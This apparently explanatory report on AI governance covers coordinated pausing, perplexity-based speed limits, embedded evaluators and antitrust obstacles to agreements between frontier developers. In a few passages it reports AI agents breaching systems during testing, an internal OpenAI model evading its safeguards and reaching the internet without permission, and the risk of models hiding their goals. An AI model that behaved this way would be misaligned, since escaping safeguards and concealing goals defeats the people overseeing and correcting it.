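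The proposals could also be stages of a single process. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how American safety rules often develop. Experts in an industry agree informally on good practice, a private body turns it into a written standard, lawmakers make the standard compulsory, and international bodies spread it to other countries. Something like this happened with cars, whose first federal safety rules drew on recommendations from an engineers' society. In AI, a body like the one Hassabis wants could write standards that a federal agency later enforces and an international forum adopts.

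One reader of O'Keefe and colleagues had written an earlier report on AI standards, and pointed out that standards are good at spreading what the best companies already do but have trouble influencing those companies. A common standard might therefore get every developer to secure its files reasonably well, but do little about problems that even the leaders have not solved, such as ensuring that a model has the intended goals.

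The American government has already restricted models without any such system. It intervened twice in the summer of 2026 because it feared cyberattacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Developers may prefer clear rules partly because they would otherwise face improvised ones.

### Would common rules favour large companies?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Startups and developers of open models would find it much harder. Axios reports that critics fear "regulatory capture", in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the biggest companies.

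Lawmakers can reduce the cost to small companies by exempting them. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework only if their revenue exceeds $500 million, and all three chief executives say they want to regulate only the most powerful models. That would spare most startups, but not companies trying to catch up with the leaders, such as Cohere, whose head called the planned standards authority a cartel.

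Open models raise a separate difficulty because a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it later. A rule requiring every developer to do those things would in effect ban open models. That would be a fair precaution if the models were dangerous enough, but otherwise it would give an unfair advantage to companies that keep their models closed.

Large companies could also shape the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues note that employees of the regulated industry hold many seats on standards bodies, and that the public has little say. They suggest that an AI standards body should publish its standards for free, keep the cost of following them low, and state honestly how much each standard reduces the risk. The last suggestion would make it harder for members to present an easy standard as a strong one.

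Capture can also make rules too weak. The White House accord places almost no burden on startups, but its signatories can probably comply without changing much.

### Rohin Shah's case against fixed promises

Most of these arrangements depend on developers promising what they will do. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, thinks this is a mistake. Speaking in a personal capacity in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, he argued that outsiders should judge companies by what they do now.

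One of Shah's reasons is that researchers keep changing their minds. A few years earlier, many wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so that the models could help with safety research. Many now want to remove such writing from the training data because a model might learn from it to play a malicious AI or evade safeguards. A company that had promised to add it would now be committed to a practice that its own researchers think is harmful.

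Shah also thinks that such promises do not bind anyone. A company can abandon one by publishing a new policy, as Anthropic had already done with some of the strong language in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Shah approved of that change, and trusts Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google is reluctant to promise anything. Shah works for Google, but the argument gained support two months after the interview, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whether or not its rivals did.

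The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that promises help companies coordinate, because each can tell the others what it will do. People who don't trust a company also need something specific to demand, since "do the right thing" is too vague to campaign for. Wiblin suggested that companies could at least promise to give access to any auditor who meets reasonable requirements. Shah agreed that this would be better but worried about leaks, because tests for weapons risks produce dangerous information and outside evaluators may guard it less well than Google does.

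Wiblin's point about coordination matters most for an agreement between rivals. In an assurance game, a developer has to predict what its rival will do next, but an audit mainly shows what the rival has already done. A promise that a company can drop at any time doesn't help much either. A law such as SB 53 helps somewhat more, because a developer may change its framework but must disclose the change publicly.

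Shah would rather have experts who spend a long time inside a company and publish their findings, with secrets removed. They would work like central bank staff, who talk to banks constantly and look at their books. If that is politically impossible, Shah would settle for detailed public scorecards. One of Shah's favourites is *AI Lab Watch*, which Zach Stein-Perlman compiled alone by reading companies' safety documents line by line. If companies came to accept such a scorecard, they might compete to do well on it.

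Shah is also sceptical about requiring tests just before each release. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so the requirement pushes them to design tests that are quick instead of thorough. Abilities usually improve gradually, so a developer can test the previous model and leave a safety margin. Shah makes an exception for tests of whether a model tends to behave badly, because small changes in training can greatly alter that tendency from one model to the next.

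Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to both sides of this argument. Shah had said that a model with bad goals could do more damage inside a company, where it has more access, than after release. Several models broke into real systems during testing, before any release rule would have applied. But a safety margin works only if developers predict abilities reasonably well, and OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated what its model could do.

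### Does checking work?

Finding a problem helps only if someone acts on it, and a company's safety staff may not have the power to act. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind's safety team can recommend against a launch, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule it. Shah does not think the team needs a veto, because its job is to give decision makers the right information.

Even a company that accepts a finding may be slow to fix the problem. A model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as running fast and speaking several languages, and Shah explains that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with the others. Developers can adjust filters outside the model more quickly, but filters cannot solve every problem. Auditors would therefore need to return later to check whether the company had made the change.

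Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. These auditors will have less support than the nuclear industry's inspectors, who had the backing of a regulator and an insurance company. The companies will also pay the auditors who inspect them, and a company with something to hide might choose a lenient one.

Public ratings could put pressure on developers, and publishing them requires no one's permission. *AI Lab Watch* is a possible counterpart to crash-test ratings, though even Shah is not sure that it is useful yet. It relies heavily on what companies write about themselves rather than on direct measurements like those from a crash test.

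A closer counterpart would run the same safety tests on every developer's models and publish the results. Shah points out that outsiders can already measure a model's capabilities once it is on sale. But they cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, so ratings could supplement inspections but not replace them.

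## Could rivals agree to slow down?

Unlike a common testing standard, an agreement on pace restricts the race between developers. A developer that skips an agreed test saves some money and perhaps a few weeks, but one that secretly keeps training while its rivals hold back gets ahead of them. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Half a year of secret training could therefore take one of them from last place to first.

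The payoff table shows roughly how much more trust this requires. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 3 for *a*, 0 for *b*, 2 for *c* and 1 for *d*, the trust threshold was one half. If the agreement is about pace instead, and the lead gained by cheating alone raises *c* to 2.8, the threshold rises to five in six. If a developer that keeps its word also falls further behind, so that *b* drops to −1, the threshold is ten in eleven. Once *c* is above 3, the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

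Most supporters of pacing want something milder than a halt. Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Developers lose less by accepting a mild limit, but violations are harder to detect. Anyone with access to a company can see whether training has stopped, whereas checking a limit on the pace of development requires an agreed way to measure that pace.

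### Two earlier plans

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping the promise would end a race by removing one competitor. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it left the details to be worked out case by case. In December 2026 it was still competing with all its rivals.

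Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed using test results as the trigger. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability, and developers put precautions in place.
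5. Developers resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. The loosest relies on public pressure. In the other three, developers sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor, or are legally required to pause.

Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach, which shows what can go wrong with the loosest version. If each company decides for itself whether a rival's problem applies to it, the third step may never happen.

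### The staff statement

Interest in a joint slowdown had been growing before the breach. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. The company planned to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rivals to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work, Scientific American reported.

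On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the breach, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

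More than 1,200 people signed. An early copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 names and anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune names Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment among the signatories. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording.

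The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. This is good evidence that many people inside these companies think they face a collective action problem. It is weaker evidence that the companies would keep an agreement, since people give up little by signing and nearly half the early signatories worked for Anthropic.

### Amodei's three steps

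Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

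Amodei had seen little point in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are capable enough to study. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities, used well, could therefore greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer admits outside evaluators, who check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei wanted governments to require this of Anthropic's rivals.
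2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need government support for some of this, including an antitrust waiver.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

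The steps can happen in any order, and some may be much harder than others. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone is admitting evaluators. This does not slow anyone down, but it could make a later agreement on pace easier to check.

Altman replied the same day, saying OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Huamani and Chan reported that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. Musk also backed the call (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026).

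The fourth large developer to endorse a slower pace that Saturday was presumably Google DeepMind. Hassabis's own proposal, for a standards body, is mostly about testing. None of these replies included a limit on the speed of AI development. Altman made the most specific promise, which was about inspection.

### Objections from industry and from critics of industry

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, like Zuckerberg, publicly opposed new rules. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on, so it could lose a lot of money in a slowdown. That does not make Huang wrong. Many others also have money at stake, as roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

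David Sacks thinks companies that want to slow down are free to do it on their own. He is right, and OpenAI's pause after the breach shows it is possible. But a company that slows down alone gets only part of the benefit, as Gan's model showed. Sacks's point is stronger as a test of sincerity, since a company that believes the danger is grave should be willing to accept some loss.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise any part that got in its way. In September Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public, which it did on 19 November.

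Karpf is also sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If their salaries are competitive, the money will come from people invested in the company's success. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

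Amodei wants the government to require evaluators, so the plan does not rely on self-regulation alone. But until a law exists, Anthropic can withdraw an evaluator's access whenever it likes. In November METR, one of the evaluators Amodei suggested, publicly criticised Anthropic for understating in a risk report how much its progress had sped up, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check it.

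### Chinese developers

Amodei calls China the toughest dilemma in pacing AI development. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for an authoritarian state to build very powerful AI first. Amodei therefore rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants the United States to keep its export controls while talking to China.

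Huamani and Chan describe the agreements with China that Amodei thinks are possible, from easiest to hardest. Both countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

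The comparison is weakest on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show how much a model has improved or whether it is designing its successor. The United States and China would probably need inspectors inside each other's companies, or some technical substitute, before either could trust an agreement to slow down. So far they have begun work on a hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful but much easier than verifying a slowdown.

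Going by Amodei's own numbers, American companies probably cannot delay for long enough unless Chinese developers slow down too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. The delay hoped for in the September essay was one or two years. If Chinese developers did not slow down, they would probably catch up before the delay was over. They might slow down somewhat, because some of them rely on copying American models through distillation, but nobody knows by how much.

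Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which probably makes an international deal unavoidable. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

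Whether Lifland's plan is better than Amodei's depends largely on how China would respond to a pause. China might take it as a sign of good faith, or use it to catch up. Lifland's plan limits that danger by letting American companies resume development, but their lead would be smaller by then.

Others doubt that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei thinks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model leads to military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of them, the United States might not be able to control its own AI. If falling behind were less dangerous, *b* would be less bad and a slowdown would be easier to accept.

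### What happened to the pace

By early December 2026, two developers had delayed training, each on its own. Developers had not reached an agreement on pace after the September statements, although chatbot subscribers had already sued four of them, alleging that they had made one.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei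 said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic took other steps that probably involved some sacrifice. Constantin reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches. The pause cannot have lasted all autumn, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

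Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They had fallen below their initial price the week before, so the rise may have had other causes. Still, it suggests that a short delay hurts a leading company less than talk of competitive pressure implies.

Meanwhile, models kept improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had beaten the index's previous record by five points. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's score.

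*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Amodei had said that this progress should slow down.

The releases and METR's estimate show that eight weeks of public agreement had not visibly slowed the two leading companies. They do not prove that the September promises were empty, because Fable 5.2 was probably well under way by then and METR made its assessment before the delay in pretraining. Google DeepMind is not known to have delayed anything, and on 29 November it credited AI's work on its own development for the latest improvement in its Gemini models.

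### A waiting period of 14 days

Anthropic also adopted a modest speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise recommends more for the industry than the company will do alone.

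Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. They estimated that a 14-day wait at each new AI model would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days, about a third of the shortest delay Amodei hoped for. The delays are small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

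In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day promise, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Even if six more generations of models came before AI became extremely dangerous, the waits would total only 84 days.

A waiting period also gives staff and evaluators time to find problems in a new model before it starts work on its successor. Two weeks might be enough to catch reckless behaviour like that in the Hugging Face breach, but probably not to detect that a model is hiding its goals.

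### A limit that rivals could share

Developers cannot agree on how fast to advance without a common measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower score usually means a more capable model. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, even though competitors can use them to see how OpenAI's models compare with their own.

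Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to go below an agreed score until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit. This resembles coordinated pausing, except that a general measure of ability would trigger the pause, so developers would not have to know in advance which danger to test for.

Developers may also have little time to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm reaches 0.70 to 0.68. OpenAI's models would take about 11 months to cross that range at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one. The data cover only 13 models,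 so the exact rates are uncertain.

Companies cannot compare their scores directly. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's even if they were equally capable. Scoring models per character of text would solve this. Developers would also need shared test material, since OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

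A perplexity limit would also miss some progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan (2026) notes that perplexity does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by spending more on that stage. Kaplan thinks a full pacing scheme would have to make up for such drawbacks, but wants to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores in return.

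Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have called for a broader limit, on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. The limit would rise as people became more capable and safety measures more trustworthy, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. There is no agreed scale for comparing AI and human intelligence, so perplexity is the more practical place to start. By 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged measurements but had not agreed on a limit or the conditions for exceeding it.

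## Does competition law allow rivals to coordinate?

A common limit on AI training might make the technology safer, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. Antitrust law exists largely to stop such agreements.

Customers gain when companies compete. If the companies agree not to, they can raise prices or improve their products more slowly, and their customers have no better alternative. Companies can usually give a respectable reason for an agreement, so courts are wary of claims of good intentions. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

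The case for cooperating on AI safety is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument, since both are based on the claim that competition makes companies careless. The case for cooperating also assumes that the gain in safety outweighs what the public loses when rivals compete less. But American courts mostly consider only an agreement's effect on competition, so an agreement could be good for the public and still be illegal.

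### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually apply it in one of two ways. They condemn some agreements as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects, typically agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing how an agreement helps competition against how it harms it.

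If three developers agreed never to charge less than $20 a month, the agreement would be illegal per se, even if $20 were a fair price and they spent the extra money on safety. If the same developers set up a joint laboratory to study jailbreaks, a court would consider whether the research improved their products and whether they also used their meetings to coordinate prices or launches.

Courts occasionally apply the rule of reason to restrictions on output too. The Supreme Court did so in a case about televised college football, because teams cannot play unless they agree on rules, though the colleges still lost. Judges may also hesitate to condemn a type of agreement they have rarely seen. Developers could cite that inexperience to defend a joint pause. The football case would help them less, because companies can sell AI without agreeing on how fast to improve it.

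A joint pause might be unlawful even if a court judged it under the rule of reason. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in favour of new legislation, warns that public safety arguments "do not fare well" under that rule. A court looks mainly at effects on the market, and much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who are not customers. Developers could more easily defend a precaution that their customers want, such as better protection of customer data.

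Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that slows down on its own, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, does not violate it, and its rivals may follow as long as each decides for itself. When there is an agreement, the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and private customers can sue over it, and private customers can win three times what they lost. One federal agency's promise not to sue therefore protects a company only from that agency.

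### Standards, joint research and official guidance

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures, and the companies can limit any damages they owe to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies must also notify the government to get the act's full benefit, a requirement that suits a formal venture better than a phone call between two engineers about a new jailbreak.

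The same act applies the rule of reason to organisations that write standards. It protects the organisation, not the companies that take part, and the organisation must have an open and balanced process. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September might therefore have to give smaller rivals a real say.

Companies sometimes abuse standards to keep competitors out of a market. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit (piping that protects electrical wires) that had helped pack a standards meeting with voters to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of the electrical code. Cohere raised the same danger when it complained that the leading AI companies are forming a cartel.

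Companies have less official guidance than they did a few years ago. From 2000, the Department of Justice and the FTC had guidelines on how they judged collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. The FTC told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal and later said it "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Berger's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*. The agencies began asking the public about new guidelines in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

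Developers can still ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. Just Security notes that this often takes months, which is too slow for a warning about an attack already under way.

### Four agreements, from least to most risky

Suppose the three leading American developers are considering four agreements. No court has ruled on anything quite like them, so this ranking is based on the general principles of competition law.

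1. Sharing incident reports carries the least risk. A report explains how a model failed, and nobody promises to sell anything different afterwards. In 2014 the two agencies stated that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, which is a similar activity. The risk rises if the reports reveal launch dates, prices or the abilities of unreleased models, because rivals could use that information to coordinate.
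2. Using a common test is slightly riskier. It helps customers compare models, and each developer remains free to release a model whatever its score. But the developers could choose a test that favours their own products, or learn too much from one another's results before launch. An independent tester who kept those results confidential would reduce the second danger.
3. Adopting a minimum safeguard carries a moderate risk because the developers are now limiting what they sell. If all three agree that their models will refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses, a legitimate researcher cannot get a less restricted model from any of them. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. It would look at whether the safeguard dealt with a real danger, whether a milder one would have worked, and whether smaller companies could afford it.
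4. Delaying a model together is by far the riskiest. Customers have to wait for a better product, and each developer can keep charging for its old one without worrying that a rival will overtake it. This looks like a restriction on output, which courts usually treat as illegal per se.

An agreement among developers on a minimum safeguard is easier to defend under competition law if any developer may go beyond it. It becomes much harder to defend if the developers also persuade cloud companies not to serve anyone who refuses to adopt the safeguard, because that would resemble a boycott.

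A pause can also take forms that are easier to defend. Felstead assesses the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Pausing under public pressure raises little concern if each company truly decides alone, and pausing because a law requires it raises none. A contract to pause carries a considerable risk. In the remaining version, the developers hire the same auditor and promise to pause whenever any of them fails a test. They might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

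The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it could also violate competition law. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that it would presumably need the rival's consent to help it, and the two would then have an agreement. The perplexity limit that Pachocki proposed in November raises the same problem. OpenAI could adopt a limit alone, but if it and Anthropic settled on a number together, they would be agreeing on how much to improve their products.

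So the agreements that would do most to slow the race are also the hardest to make legally. Courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so developers who signed one anyway, hoping that nobody sued, would have to trust each other to keep it.

### European law

EU law also prohibits agreements between rivals that restrict competition, but it has a written exception for those that bring enough benefit. The companies must show that the agreement improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, an accusation much like the one in the American smog-control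 case. But it did not object to the same companies agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. European officials may be hard to persuade that a slowdown deserves the exception. In September 2026 the EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1. The plaintiffs want three times their losses and a court order against the alleged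 agreement.

The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their deal in public on 12 September, though plaintiffs usually have to uncover a secret one. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer. Within about an hour Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement, a working group that they say had met regularly since then, and OpenAI's confirmation that it had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks.

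Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and relies heavily on what the companies said about antitrust law. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the law was a problem, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as proof of intent. This reading is harsh, since a careful company would also ask for permission before acting. But if a court accepts it, companies will have a reason to stop asking for permission in public.

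The claimed harm is a product that improves too slowly. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription would have been worth $25 to a customer after a year of normal progress, but is worth only $23 because the companies slowed down. The customer has lost $2 a month and could claim three times that, or $6. Such a loss is very hard to measure because nobody can observe the models that faster competition would have produced. The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued, but argue that it had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models.

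The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies are faking their fears about safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption.

By 3 October the companies had not responded in court. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. The court had not yet decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

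The companies' most obvious defence is that they share an opinion but never made an agreement. Nobody named a speed limit on 12 September, and Altman's clearest promise was only to admit evaluators. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a conspiracy suit based mainly on companies behaving alike. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing stronger models in the autumn, which helps the defence. The plaintiffs could point to both companies' training delays, but each company appears to have decided alone.

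The evidence known so far therefore looks too weak to prove an agreement to slow down, though internal documents could change that. The suit may still discourage cooperation, because defending it is expensive and anything the companies say about pacing could become evidence. They may also have to tell a judge that they never agreed to slow down together, even though they want the public to believe they are serious about doing so.

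### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, thought developers didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety. Both positions can be right, because Lehane was talking about safety work in general, whereas Amodei's plan included limits on the rate of progress. Developers probably need a waiver to agree on such limits, but not to share incident reports.

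The companies' requests may have become broader. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" suggests that the companies want to protect their position from newcomers. Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both stricter rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

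Ferguson has a point, since developers would not need an exemption if the law required them all to slow down. But Congress may take years to pass such a law, and a company that expects AI to become dangerous before then could sincerely want both the law and an exemption. Another senior American official was more open, and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

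Some critics think developers can discuss safety without an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is less suspicious of the companies but also thinks the waiver debate makes the law sound stricter than it is. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing ways for developers to work together on safety, with different amounts of protection and oversight.

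In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One of the two positions it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles are enough to identify genuine cooperation. The experts also considered whether the antitrust agencies should give clearer guidance. Guidance would help companies predict what the agencies will do, but only legislation could reliably stop subscribers from suing.

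### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced such legislation on 23 July 2026. Claims Journal describes the bill as an exemption for sharing information, but under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI.

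The exemption covers six kinds of risk:

- Hostile countries stealing, copying or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helping someone to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons.
- Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- People losing much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
- AI improving itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these dangers.
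- Weak security that could lead to one of these dangers or let a hostile country in.

Many other harms are missing, such as biased decisions or fake intimate images. An agreement on those would get no protection from the bill.

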